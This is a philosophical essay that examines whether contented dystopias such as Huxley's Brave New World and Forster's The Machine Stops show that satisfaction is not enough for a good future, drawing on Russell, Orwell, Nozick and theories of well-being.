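# Contented dystopias: do they show that satisfaction is not enough for a good future?

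## What is a contented dystopia, and what is it meant to show?

A contented dystopia is a fictional society that its author presents as bad although most of its members are satisfied. The best-known example is the World State of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), where breeding, conditioning and a pleasant drug keep nearly everyone cheerful. E. M. Forster described an earlier one in the story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Many readers recoil from these societies, and philosophers and critics often cite this reaction as proof that a good future needs more than satisfied people. That inference depends on several disputable claims about the stories, about their readers and about evidence.

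Bertrand Russell stated the puzzle in *We Don't Want to be Happy*, his review of *Brave New World*, in the year the novel came out. Caitrin Nicol (2007) quotes the review's main passages in *Brave New World at 75*. After describing the comforts of the World State, Russell wrote that it must "arouse disgust in every normal reader". He tried hard to believe that such a well-regulated world would improve on his own. At moments he could think so, but he wrote, "I can never make myself feel it". One source of this revulsion, he thought, was that people value happiness less than they sometimes think they do. Two years earlier, The Spectator's *For the Sad and Lonely*, a notice of Russell's own book on happiness, had dismissed the idea that anyone does not want to be happy.

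Russell's further explanation was that the idea of moulding human beings scientifically shocks people because they believe they choose what they will be. He called this feeling irrational. Haphazard pleasures and pains also shape an ordinary child's tastes, and the moral propaganda a child hears is meant to shape its character, just as Huxley's whispering machines are. He argued that people therefore accept clumsy moulding and "only object when it is done well", because they cling to an illusion of freedom that the citizens of the World State live comfortably without.

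The philosopher who reported the recoil also tried to explain part of it away. His remark about happiness is also psychological, since it describes what people value and leaves open whether they are right to value it. Anyone who cites *Brave New World* against a merely pleasant future needs the stronger claim that something besides happiness really is valuable.

Russell had already sketched a society of this kind in his book *The Scientific Outlook* (1931). As Papineau summarises it in *Preface The Scientific Outlook*, the rulers sterilise most of the population, let a small selected group breed, and educate children to be either governors or workers. Russell had lived with the idea for longer than most of Huxley's readers, and he still found it distasteful after deliberately trying to argue himself out of that reaction. This gives his reaction some weight, but it is still one man's report,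 and in using the word "normal" he assumed an agreement that he had not checked. Many early reviewers were more annoyed with Huxley than with the World State.

### Comfort and terror

Satisfaction here means feeling good and being pleased with one's life, as the person would report it. The sufficiency claim is that a future is good if everyone in it is, and stays, satisfied. A comfortable society that later collapses into misery is not a counterexample, because its people do not stay satisfied. A satisfied future need not be the best one possible for the claim to hold, but a single clear case of a lastingly satisfied society that is not good would refute it.

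A contented dystopia tests whether satisfaction is enough better than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) does. The author of a contented dystopia has taken out most of the suffering, so readers can notice whether their revulsion goes with it. Orwell's rulers hold that power lies "in inflicting pain and humiliation", in a passage that Partisan Review (1949) reprinted soon after publication. Diana Trilling, reviewing the novel in The Nation, observed that these rulers need take no account of people's welfare and have liquidated love, art, pleasure and comfort. Every serious theory of value condemns such a society, even the crudest one, on which only pleasure and pain count, so hatred of it is no evidence about whether satisfaction is enough.

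It is harder to say how much else the author has taken out. In *Freedom and Happiness*, a 1946 review of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, Orwell found "no power-hunger, no sadism, no hardness of any kind" in Huxley's world. He wrote that everyone there is happy "in a vacuous way", and that life is so pointless that it is difficult to believe the society could last. But in a 1949 letter to Orwell, printed as *1984 v a brave new world*, Huxley predicted that rulers would find infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis more efficient than clubs and prisons. They could satisfy their lust for power just as completely by "suggesting people into loving their servitude".

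A reader who takes Huxley's later view sees a tyranny with good manners. One who takes Orwell's sees an empty arrangement that nobody much wants to dominate. Both may recoil, but not from the same thing. (*We* itself makes a poor test. Its Single State claims to have restored happiness by removing freedom, but it also spies on its citizens through glass walls and executes them in public.)

### The argument, premise by premise

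Set out in full, the case against the sufficiency claim has four premises. Each has an obvious line of attack.

1. The people in the society are satisfied. (Perhaps they are not: a population that needs a drug for every disappointment may be less content than its slogans.)
2. Readers judge the society bad. (Some do not, and others mean only that it could be better.)
3. The judgment responds to something other than missing satisfaction. (Readers may quietly doubt that the happiness is real or will last, whatever the author stipulates.)
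4. Such judgments are evidence about value. (They may come from habit, squeamishness or the novelist's skill.)

If all four premises hold, we have evidence that satisfaction does not suffice for a good future, but not proof, because the last premise does not make readers infallible. Philosophers call the readers' judgments intuitions, meaning judgments about a case that a person does not infer from a theory. Russell's review contains an example, since his theorising inclined him to approve of the World State but he still felt disgust at it. The review also shows how someone can accept most of the argument and reject a late step. Russell agreed that people care about more than happiness, but denied that the part of his disgust concerned with freedom deserved any trust.

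The word "bad" is also ambiguous. Russell asked whether the World State would improve on the world of 1932, in the middle of the Depression. A person could answer yes and still think it a wretched place for history to end up. A person could also think it good, though well short of the best that people might achieve. These verdicts are compatible, and the second does not count against the sufficiency claim. For the argument to work, readers must judge that the society is not good, not merely that they would prefer something better.

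### Lives, rulers and the whole

Readers who agree that the World State is bad may be judging different things: how well the inhabitants' lives go for them, whether the rulers wrong them, or whether the future as a whole is good.

Suppose a doctor slips a harmless drug into a widower's tea. His grief lifts, and he enjoys his remaining twenty years without ever finding out. Many people would say that his life went better for him but that the doctor wronged him. If he had asked for the drug, his life would have gone just as well and nobody would have wronged him. Now suppose every bereaved person asks for it, and after a century nobody mourns anyone for longer than an afternoon. Each life is pleasant and each person consented, but someone might still think the world was poorer with so little mourning.

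Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral and aesthetic value with the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Some would go further and say that a universe containing only a beautiful picture would have some value, even with nobody in it to benefit. Others find that absurd. Their disagreement bears on the third question because it is about whether a world can be better or worse in a way that makes no difference to anyone's life.

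The sufficiency claim is about the future as a whole, and its most natural defence has two parts. The first is that a satisfied person's life goes well for that person. The second is that a future is good when everyone's life in it goes well, which is supported by welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value. An opponent can reject the first part on the grounds that Huxley's cheerful factory workers are leading poor lives, or accept that they are doing fine but reject the second part on the grounds that humanity has wasted its prospects.

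A reader may instead be disgusted by the conduct of the Controllers, the officials who run the World State, but this disgust does not by itself count against the sufficiency claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so a person could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still forbid all interference with other people's choices. By the same reasoning, a person could believe that the inhabitants live very well and that nobody had any right to make them live that way. The disgust counts against the sufficiency claim only if the rulers' wrongdoing also makes the future itself worse, which many people believe but the disgust alone does not establish.

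### What makes a life go well

There are three standard families of theory about well-being. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better in themselves and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them.

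The name of the middle family can mislead. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that, on such a theory, the desire has to come true, and the feeling of having it satisfied is not what counts. If a mother wants her son to be safe at sea, her desire is satisfied if he is safe, whether or not she hears the news. Being pleased with one's life, which is half of satisfaction as defined above, is different again, but it is connected to desire theories. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper, argues that the view that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life is indistinguishable from a desire theory based on a person's desires about their life as a whole.

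The argument from contented dystopias has the same structure as the most famous argument against hedonism. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He thought that people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

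Nozick's experience machine is a cleaner test of hedonism than Huxley's novel. People enter the tank voluntarily. Others can plug in too, so nobody has a duty to stay out and look after them, and in the 1989 version the suppliers are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. Nozick also asks whether life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. Huxley's novel has none of these controls. His citizens never chose their condition, and officials manage them from the time they are embryos in bottles.

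Philosophical examples can reintroduce the same complications, however. Nozick's 1989 text also describes a person whose great satisfactions rest on deceptions they never detect: critics and friends only pretend to admire their work, their spouse is unfaithful, and their children loathe them. Few people would want that life for their own child. But many people in the example behave badly, and some of the discomfort it produces may be a reaction to them.

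*Brave New World* is in one way a harder test for desire theories than the experience machine. Desire theories can easily explain what is wrong with the machine, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating it. That explanation doesn't apply to the World State, where the Director of Hatcheries says that all conditioning aims at "liking what you've got to do". The citizens want promiscuity, gadgets and cheerful company, and they really get them, so a simple desire theory has to say that their lives go well.

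The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gentler case with the same difficulty. A young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood may stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives would be like, so he stays, though he might well have been better off outside. Some desire theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. That may help with the monk, but it is less clear that it helps with a worker whose makers designed both body and desires, because the worker might hear all the facts and still want the same things. An objective-list theorist can easily say what is missing from that worker's life, but must then tell a contented person that their life is poor by a standard they do not share.

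Hedonists can accept that the thought of the machine repels them. Their best reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the repulsion is useful. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, while people who believe that writing, friendship or sport are worthwhile in themselves become absorbed in them and enjoy life more. The belief would therefore be worth having even if pleasure were all that mattered. Russell treats freedom in a similar way. He says that human life as he knew it would be intolerable without the illusion of freedom, so people hold on to it and shudder at a world that has given it up. Both explanations give a reason why people would have the feeling whether or not it was correct, but neither proves that it is mistaken. The encyclopedia also criticizes philosophers who reject hedonism after only a brief discussion of the experience machine.

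## Are the people of Brave New World really satisfied?

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) is set in London in the year 632 of a calendar that begins with Henry Ford's first Model T. Ten Controllers rule two billion people, who tell one another that everybody is happy now. The argument that satisfaction is not enough for a good future depends on this slogan being roughly true, since otherwise readers may only be recoiling from hidden misery.

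Bernard Marx, a resentful psychologist, takes Lenina Crowne, who works with embryos, on holiday to a Savage Reservation in New Mexico, where people still marry, pray and grow old. There they meet Linda, a Londoner who got lost on a similar holiday over twenty years earlier, and her son John, who thinks in lines from Shakespeare. Bernard brings them both to London. John, whom everyone calls the Savage, falls in love with Lenina but drives her away in horror when she undresses for him. After Linda dies from heavy doses of soma, the State's pleasure drug, he tries to free a crowd of hospital workers by throwing their soma ration out of a window. The police take him to Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, and the two men argue about what people have given up for civilization. John then becomes a hermit in a Surrey lighthouse. Sightseers come to watch him whip himself, and he hangs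 himself.

Evidence that the citizens are not satisfied has to come from the people the State made. John's unhappiness does not count, because the State did not raise him.

### How the State makes people content

Mond says that people in the World State "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." The government achieves this partly by giving them more, but mostly by shaping what they want, starting before birth.

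Embryos grow in bottles. An egg from the two upper castes, the Alphas and Betas, produces one embryo. Technicians make each Gamma, Delta or Epsilon egg divide into as many as ninety-six identical embryos, and they give the lower castes less oxygen, which stunts the brain first and then the skeleton. An Epsilon so treated grows up without the abilities that would make the job unbearable. Other treatments prepare embryos for particular jobs. Future miners and steel workers in the tropics pass through cool tunnels where hard X-rays make them dread the cold. Future rocket engineers grow in rotating bottles, where staff half starve them when they are upright and double their food when they are upside down, so that they are happiest standing on their heads.

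The training continues in the nursery. Nurses let eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off sirens and send electric shocks through the floor. After about two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The State wants them to hate books because they might read something that undid the training, and to hate flowers for economic reasons. It used to teach the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay to travel there, but they bought nothing there because flowers are free. It now teaches them to hate nature and to love country sports that need expensive equipment. A Delta's pleasures thus depend on what keeps the factories busy. The planners want people to like their lives, but they show no interest in finding the life a person would like best.

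Sleep-teaching, the next stage of conditioning, failed as a way of teaching facts. A boy who could recite a whole sentence about the Nile burst into tears when asked to name the longest river in Africa. But it works for attitudes, which a child can absorb without understanding anything. Beta children hear whispers under their pillows that Alphas work too hard, that Epsilons are stupid, and that they themselves are glad to be Betas. The lesson plays 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. Henry Foster, Lenina's regular lover, tells her that if she were an Epsilon, she would be just as thankful not to be an Alpha. Nearly every preference in the World State is what philosophers call adaptive, meaning that a person formed it by adjusting to limited options or by being trained to want only what is available.

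Mond also tells some students that feeling builds up in the time between a desire and its fulfilment, and becomes violent when it has only one outlet. He compares it to water under pressure, which makes a fierce jet if the pipe has one hole but only a trickle from each hole if it has twenty. The State has therefore abolished parents, marriage and romance, and it treats promiscuity as a duty. Fanny is shocked that her friend Lenina has seen nobody but Henry for four months. Doctors keep bodies youthful until about sixty, when people die quickly. Small children play in the hospital for the dying two mornings a week and get chocolate cream on days when somebody dies, so that they learn to see death as ordinary.

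The rulers also remove whatever might give people a standard of comparison. They have closed the museums and suppressed every book from before year 150 of their calendar. They let scientists work only on immediate practical problems. Bernard estimates that a student has heard at least a quarter of a million warnings against solitude. Electric signs over central London hide the stars. Soma relieves any distress that remains, without causing a headache afterwards.

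If the methods work, a Delta who seems pleased with his life really is pleased with it, even though other people arranged for him to be.

### The people it fails

What the citizens say about themselves is poor evidence that the methods work. When Lenina agrees with Henry that everybody is happy now, she is repeating words she heard 150 times a night for twelve years. After a Solidarity Service, a fortnightly ritual of soma, hymns and sex, Bernard tells a woman named Fifi Bradlaugh that it was wonderful, although he has never felt more alone. But Huxley's narrator, who can see into the characters' minds, confirms that Fifi feels "a rich and living peace". Benito Hoover, one of Lenina's admirers, is so good-natured that people think he could live without soma.

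Bernard is a weaker exception than he first appears. He is eight centimetres shorter than the standard Alpha, which gossips blame on alcohol added by mistake to the bottle he grew in. Women laugh at him, and he fears that his inferiors do too. When the Savage's celebrity makes him fashionable, he finds that the world suits him after all, and he boasts of having had six girls in a week. Most of his discontent is about his position, and the State could prevent it with better quality control of its embryos. But some of it is deeper, as when he hovers over the Channel at night and wants to look at the sea in silence because it makes him feel more himself. He asks Lenina whether she wouldn't like to be happy in her own way.

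Helmholtz Watson, Bernard's friend, has no such grievance. He is handsome, athletic and successful, and is rumoured to have had 640 lovers in under four years. He has enjoyed everything his society offers and concluded that all of it is second best. He writes slogans for a living and feels that he could say something important, but he doesn't know what. His superiors rightly suspect that he is a little too able. Better bottling would have helped him only by making him less intelligent.

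Lenina is the exception that should worry Mond most, because nobody suspects an accident in her bottle and she believes the slogans. She still drifts into seeing one man for months, and after meeting the Savage she wants nobody else. She tries dozens of other men and takes soma, but "in the intervals" she still likes him. Distracted, she forgets whether she has given an embryo its injection against sleeping sickness, and twenty-two years later a young administrator dies of the disease. Even the sensible Fanny admits she is not always keen on promiscuity, and says one has to make the effort. The Director of the hatchery, a stickler for convention, still dreams of searching for Linda, whom he lost in a thunderstorm on a holiday in New Mexico. He tells Bernard that Alphas have a duty to be infantile "even against their inclination." If the State had fitted people's desires to their lives as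 well as Mond claims, they would not need effort or a sense of duty to live as the State requires.

Linda's death is more horrible, but it is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction. Back in London she takes as much as twenty grammes of soma a day. Her doctor expects this to kill her within a month or two, but he approves because he cannot make her young again. She lies smiling in front of a television until her son, furious that she has mistaken him for an old lover, shakes her awake. She dies at forty-four, struggling for breath and terrified. The other patients on the ward are in their sixties and meet death with blank indifference. Her case shows that nobody there but her son much minds whether she lives, which doesn't mean that people there are unhappy.

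Soma is a larger difficulty because almost everyone takes it. Mond gives students a scale of doses: half a gramme for a half-holiday, one gramme for a weekend, two for a trip to "the gorgeous East" and three for "a dark eternity on the moon". Factory workers, whom he describes as the happiest people in the State, receive four half-gramme tablets after each day's work and six on Saturdays. On his scale, that is enough for the trip to the East on ordinary workdays and the one to the moon every Saturday.

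Mond could reply that pleasure from a drug is still pleasure, just as someone who sees well with glasses does see well. But satisfaction also includes being pleased with one's life, and someone who needs to escape from their life every evening is perhaps not very pleased with it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since many people who like their lives also enjoy a drink after work.

The satisfaction of the lowest caste is even harder to judge. An Epsilon lift operator brings his passengers up to the roof, where the sunlight sends him into raptures. A loudspeaker orders him down again, and he sinks back into what Huxley calls "his own habitual stupor." He does not seem unhappy, but he may be incapable of holding any opinion about his life, in which case calling him satisfied is a stretch. The lower castes make up eight-ninths of the population, but Huxley seldom writes from their point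 of view, and his class attitudes probably colour how he portrays them.

The story is also biased in the other direction, because a novelist needs conflict and so follows the few people who don't fit. Mond makes the same point when he says that nobody can make tragedies without social instability. A fair sample of upper-caste Londoners would include many people like Henry Foster, who plays Obstacle Golf, admires the phosphorus recovery at the crematorium, and feels melancholy only briefly.

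So most of the citizens who are capable of being satisfied probably are, though they need more help than Mond admits. That makes the World State a contented dystopia, but it doesn't quite refute the sufficiency claim, which concerns a future in which *everyone* is satisfied. Helmholtz and Lenina are not. The State sends people like Helmholtz to islands such as Iceland and the Falklands, and Mond remarks that without the islands he would have to put them in the lethal chamber. To use the novel as a counterexample, a reader has to amend it by imagining that the technicians have perfected their methods, so that nobody turns out like Helmholtz or falls in love like Lenina. Anyone who is no longer revolted by this amended world was reacting to the few unhappy people. But many people will find it worse than the original, because nobody is left who could notice what was missing.

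### Mond's case and the Savage's answer

Mond begins with art. He argues that tragedy needs violent passions and terrible losses, and that a stable society has neither. Its people could not write anything like *Othello* and would not understand it if someone else did. Earlier in the novel, when the Savage reads *Romeo and Juliet* aloud, Helmholtz admires the language but laughs until he cries at the idea of parents forcing a girl to marry. He concludes that a writer has to be "hurt and upset" to find really penetrating phrases.

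The argument about science is different, since happy people could presumably do physics. Mond objects that any discovery may change how people live or what they believe, and that either change threatens the stability on which happiness depends. He was once a promising physicist whose unauthorised research nearly got him sent to an island, but he chose a place on the Controllers' Council instead. Now he bans a biology paper that he considers masterly, because its account of purpose might lead clever readers to think that life has some goal beyond well-being, which he thinks is "quite possibly true".

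Mond treats religion and heroism in much the same way. He says people used to turn to God as age took away their pleasures, which no longer happens in the World State. Heroes appear only where there are wars or divided loyalties, so he regards heroism as a symptom of political inefficiency. He also says that after the Nine Years' War, which was fought with anthrax bombs, people were willing to let the government control even their appetites in return for a quiet life.

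Mond, the novel's ablest defender of the World State, accepts that happiness is not the only thing of value, which a thoroughgoing hedonist would deny. When the Savage says that *Othello* is better than the feelies, films that the audience can touch and smell, Mond replies that of course it is. He also believes there is probably a God. He argues that humanity has given up some real goods to obtain another that it needs more. His position is compatible with the sufficiency claim, which leaves room for a better world, but not with the view that satisfaction is all that counts.

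Mond later tries to take the point back. When the Savage says that a man who spends his days on easy pleasures has been degraded, Mond asks what he has been degraded from. He argues that the man is a perfect citizen by the State's standard, and that one has to stick to one set of rules. But Mond was not using the State's standard when he ranked *Othello* above the feelies. The Savage quotes *Troilus and Cressida* to argue that a thing's value lies partly in the thing and not only in the person who prizes it. Mond replies only that this is going rather far, but it is close to the idea behind objective-list theories.

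The weakest step in Mond's argument is the claim that people must choose between happiness and everything he has given up. Huxley describes several people who are happy in ways the State does not provide. As a boy on the Reservation, John spends a day learning to make clay pots and feels "an intense, absorbing happiness". At the lighthouse he catches himself singing while he carves a bow, though he is ashamed of enjoying himself. Helmholtz seems profoundly happy after writing a poem about solitude that may cost him his job. When he, Bernard and John say goodbye, they are happy because their sadness shows how much they like one another. Mond may be right that happiness of this sort could not keep a whole society stable, but that is a political claim that needs separate evidence and doesn't follow from the nature of happiness.

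The Savage argues that life in the World State is too easy, because the State abolishes hardship that people should either endure or fight. Mond replies that citizens receive a monthly treatment, the Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenalin and has all the tonic effects of rage and fear without the inconveniences. The Savage says that he likes the inconveniences, and that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is then claiming the right to be unhappy, to grow old and impotent, to have syphilis and cancer, to go hungry and to catch typhoid. After a long silence, the Savage claims all of these rights.

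The Savage's reply is magnificent, but he should not have accepted Mond's terms. He asked for poetry and danger, and Mond added typhoid to the list. Shakespeare's audience lived with plague and lice, but a person can read *Othello* without them. The Savage could have refused and asked Mond to show that he could not have some of these things without the rest.

A right to be unhappy also does not imply that unhappiness is good. It is a claim to self-determination, people's power to shape their own lives and their society's direction. A person could defend it while hoping that nobody will ever want to use it. The Savage does not always respect this right in others. When the hospital workers ignore his speech about freedom, he tells them he will make them free "whether you want to or not". Mond tells the Savage he is welcome to his right, but then refuses to let him join Helmholtz and Bernard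 on an island because Mond wants to go on with the experiment.

### Cyprus and Ireland

Mond supports his case with two experiments. The Savage has asked why the State doesn't make everybody an Alpha, since it can produce whatever it likes from the bottles. Mond answers that the Controllers tried this in the year 473. They cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants, resettled it with 22,000 specially prepared Alphas, gave them all the farms and factories, and left them to run their own affairs. The settlers farmed the land badly, went on strike in every factory, and schemed to get better jobs or keep the good ones they had. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that a stable society needs a large majority who are content with dull work because they are incapable of anything else.

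The second experiment was on working hours. Lower-caste workers do seven and a half hours of light, simple labour a day, and Mond says it would be technically easy to cut this to three or four. More than a century and a half earlier, the Controllers put all of Ireland on a four-hour day. This led to unrest and a large increase in soma consumption. Since then the State has left thousands of labour-saving inventions unused, and it keeps a third of the population on the land because growing food takes longer than synthesising it.

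Huxley made these results up, so they show only what he wanted a clever Controller to be able to say. We can still ask what they would show if they were real.

The Cyprus result would be alarming, but it would not show that intelligent people cannot govern themselves. The State had bred and trained the settlers for Alpha work, so they were not a fair sample of intelligent people. Mond says that such a man would go mad if he had to do an Epsilon's job, and the settlers had presumably also grown up with the usual lessons in contempt for the castes that do such work. Nobody had prepared them to share out unpleasant work or to settle a dispute without a superior. The experiment also used only one island and had no comparison group. The final petition shows only that the survivors of a war that killed 86 per cent of the settlers preferred the Controllers to more fighting, not that they preferred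 them to a decently run republic.

The Irish result has a similar flaw. The State had taught these workers to dislike books and being alone, and had left them with only a few organised amusements. It then gave them three and a half extra hours a day and found that they didn't know how to use them. At most, this shows that people trained to be incapable of using leisure don't benefit from it. A fair test would need workers who had been raised from infancy without that training.

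In Cyprus, people fought over who should do the drudgery. In Ireland, the State found that it could remove much of the drudgery but that its workers had no use for the extra time. The obvious next experiment, which Mond does not mention, would have been to settle an island with people who could use free time and give them labour-saving machines. The islands for misfits may come close. Mond says that they hold the most interesting men and women in the world, and he almost envies Helmholtz for going. He reports no civil wars there, though he doesn't say who does the drudgery.

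The Irish experiment also weakens Mond's claim about how happy the workers are. He treats the rise in soma consumption as a sign that the shorter day had made people less happy. By that reasoning, the standard ration of two grammes a day suggests that there was already a fair amount of unhappiness. Mond could answer that only the increase matters and that the ordinary ration is just part of a pleasant evening. Even so, the Irish workers took more of the drug as soon as they had extra free time, so their contentment seems to have depended on not having it.

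### Huxley's later verdicts

In his 1946 foreword to the novel, Huxley wrote that he now thought its most serious defect was that the Savage has only two options, an insane life in Utopia or the life of a primitive in an Indian village, which is more human in some respects but "hardly less queer and abnormal" in others. As a younger man, Huxley had found it amusing, and possibly true, that people have free will in order to choose between insanity and lunacy, but he no longer thought so. He also admitted that, for dramatic effect, he had often let the Savage talk more rationally than his upbringing would allow.

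If he rewrote the book, he said, he would add a community of exiles from the World State living inside the Reservation. They would run a decentralised economy and a co-operative politics, use science to serve people, and devote their religion to the pursuit of what he called "man's Final End", a direct knowledge of God or ultimate reality. They would still care about the greatest happiness, but it would come second to this end. (His last novel, *Island*, is about a society of roughly this kind.)

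The admission weakens a common reading of the debate as a choice between comfort and freedom, in which readers take the Savage's side. His whip and his suicide don't represent freedom fairly, and neither do the feelies represent happiness fairly, so a reader can reject both lives without learning which of the missing goods matter. In the third option, Huxley chooses those goods according to his own religious convictions, which many people who dislike the World State do not share.

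In the foreword, Huxley calls the citizens' world a "happier and more stable world", perhaps ironically, and predicts that future governments will pay for huge research projects on "the problem of happiness", by which he means making people love their servitude. He thinks one of the inventions they will need is a better substitute for alcohol, because people feel the need to take frequent holidays from reality, "however Utopian" it is. If he is right, no society could satisfy people without something like soma, so Lenina's use of it doesn't show that the engineers made a mistake. And if we said that satisfaction is enough for a good future only when it doesn't depend on drugs, we would then be describing a future that nobody could build.

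In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) gave a psychological reason for the prediction he had made in his letter to Orwell. He argued that punishment stops unwanted behaviour for a while but leaves the tendency in place and does psychological damage, whereas rewarding the behaviour rulers want works better in the long run. He saw both methods in the Soviet Union of the time, which paid its scientists and managers handsomely and controlled its poorer workers mainly by threats. He wrote that Orwell's rulers inflict pain, while those of the World State inflict "a hardly less humiliating pleasure."

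That phrase fits the novel badly, because Mond does not seem to enjoy humiliating anyone and he regrets giving up science. But the comparison makes it clear that Huxley's complaint was never that the citizens feel bad. If pleasure is the means of control, citizens will feel more of it as the control becomes more effective.

In the same book Huxley comes close to stating a theory of value. He writes that there is no value except in relation to life and awareness, and that societies are good only insofar as they help individuals realise their potential and lead happy and creative lives. This puts him near the welfarists. He thinks the World State is bad because the people in it are living badly, even when they enjoy it, and not because humanity as a whole has wasted an opportunity that matters apart from anyone's life.

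To explain how that could be, Huxley borrows from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who held that the most hopeless victims of mental illness are people who have adjusted perfectly to a sick society. Neurotics at least have symptoms, which show that part of them still resists. By this account, Bernard's sulks are a better sign than Fifi's bliss. But Fromm also writes of despair that people hide under a frantic pursuit of work and pleasure. If Fifi is hiding despair, she is not satisfied, and her case is irrelevant to the sufficiency claim. If she is not, calling her ill means judging her by a standard of health that does not depend on how she feels or what she wants. Huxley would need to defend that standard, and her contentment cannot be his only evidence that she falls short of it.

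## What do The Machine Stops and other stories of comfortable rule add?

The citizens of Huxley's World State are content largely because technicians built them to be. Readers who recoil from them may be objecting to growing people in bottles and conditioning them with electric shocks, and might not object to contentment that people had drifted into by themselves. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined people who moved underground for comfort and slowly lost the ability to live anywhere else. Later writers put a guardian, an economic planner or an autopilot in charge of people much like their readers. Each of them left out something Huxley had included, though most also added something that spoils the comparison.

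### Vashti's room

In "The Machine Stops", Vashti lives alone in a small underground room, where she presses buttons for food, music, hot baths and literature. A worldwide apparatus called the Machine provides all of this. She knows several thousand people. She sees them on a screen-like plate and gives them ten-minute lectures on subjects such as the music of the Australian period. The plate doesn't show fine differences of expression, so she can't be sure whether her son Kuno looks sad, but her society long ago settled for "good enough". The only book she owns is the Machine's instruction manual. At bedtime she glances round as if someone might be watching, then kisses it three times.

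Vashti is less clearly satisfied than she seems. Her life goes "peacefully forward", and she believes that she is growing more spiritual. But she is irritable from the first page, finds the new food horrible, and dislikes her bed, which comes in only one size. After an unsuccessful lecture she sometimes asks for euthanasia, and is refused because deaths may not exceed births. Forster partly means this as a joke about how lightly she takes dying, but the requests also suggest that she is not steadily pleased with her life. She would certainly say that she preferred it to any other, so she counts as satisfied by a modest standard, though she has less fun than Lenina Crowne.

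In "The Machine Stops", Forster explains Vashti mostly by a history of convenience. She isn't drugged or taught in her sleep. An earlier civilization used transport to take people to things, but hers uses it to bring things to people. Every place came to look the same, so people stopped travelling, and now the tunnel outside her door frightens her. On her way to an air-ship, the man in front of her drops his copy of the Machine's manual. The floors in their rooms lift dropped books back up, but this one doesn't, so he feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the book there. Vashti treads on its pages. People never touch each other. When Vashti stumbles away from a sunbeam and an attendant catches her, she is outraged, and the attendant apologizes for not letting her fall.

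Forster complicates an otherwise very clean case by including some selective breeding. Officials examine every infant at birth and kill those who seem likely to grow too strong, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in a room. The governing Committee also decides who may become a parent, and it turns Kuno down because it doesn't want more people like him. But this breeding selects for weak bodies, and nothing in the story suggests that it produced Vashti's fear of tunnels or her taste for lectures. The rest of her world would still make sense without the infanticide, whereas Huxley's World State depends on growing people in bottles.

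### Kuno's hills

Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and wants his mother to visit him. She replies that she can already see him. When she finally makes the two-day journey, she looks down at the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, and shuts out each view with a metal blind because it gives her no ideas.

Kuno tells Vashti that he has been to the surface and that the Committee has threatened him with Homelessness, which means death by exposure to the outer air. She is puzzled because anyone may go up with a respirator and a permit. His offence was to find "a way of my own", a phrase he has to repeat to her. He had begun by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he was tired, which taught him again that "near" means a place he can get to quickly on foot. He reasoned that the workmen who built the city must have needed ventilation shafts, and he found one behind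 the tiles of a railway tunnel. He trained for the climb by holding out his pillow at arm's length. At the top, he hung from the handle of a great metal stopper until the air pressure blew them both out of the ground.

Kuno landed in a grassy hollow in Wessex, bleeding from the nose and ears, and survived by breathing the air escaping from the shaft. He saw low, colourless hills, which he admitted would not impress someone who had crossed the Himalayas. After dark the Mending Apparatus, a swarm of long white worms that repaired damage to the Machine, sealed the leak and dragged him back down, along with all the loose brushwood and ferns.

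A hedonist can easily reply that the Machine's people might simply feel better if they went outdoors more. Kuno says he was "ridiculously cheerful" in his hollow, and he seems to have had a better day there than his mother has in the whole story. But Kuno's complaint is that the Machine has robbed people of the sense of space and of touch and paralysed their wills, and that they built it to do their will but can no longer make it do so. He would count these as losses even if nobody minded them, and Vashti doesn't mind them.

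### Ideas at tenth hand

In the years after Kuno's escape, the authorities abolish respirators, so nobody can visit the surface. A few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, but then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures on the sea. One of the most advanced thinkers warns the public to "Beware of first-hand ideas!" He recommends learning about the French Revolution through his account of what one person thought another thought, and so on back to Mirabeau. He hopes for a generation that will see the Revolution as it would have happened in the days of the Machine, and his audience applauds enthusiastically.

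In *Brave New World*, people are ignorant because the Controllers have locked up the old books. For most of their lives, Vashti's friends in *The Machine Stops* could have gone up to look at the sea, but they didn't care to. Their manual is wrong about some things, including the number of ways out, but there is no sign that anyone is lying to them. This helps to separate two objections that Huxley's novel combines. Someone who objects to contented dystopias because they rely on deception should find little wrong here, but anyone who thinks losing touch with the world is bad in itself will find Vashti's case nearly as bad as Lenina's.

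There is also no real ruler, like Mustapha Mond, for Kuno to object to, so he can argue only with his mother. The Central Committee announces the end of respirators and, soon afterwards, the return of religion, but Forster writes that it no more caused these changes than kings caused the wars of their time. It gave way to a pressure whose source nobody knew. People pray to the Machine, some through the blue plates and others through the lifts, though they carefully avoid the word "religion" and the Machine is still in theory a human tool. Anyone who rejects "undenominational Mechanism" is in danger of Homelessness. Each technician understands a portion of the works, and nobody understands the whole.

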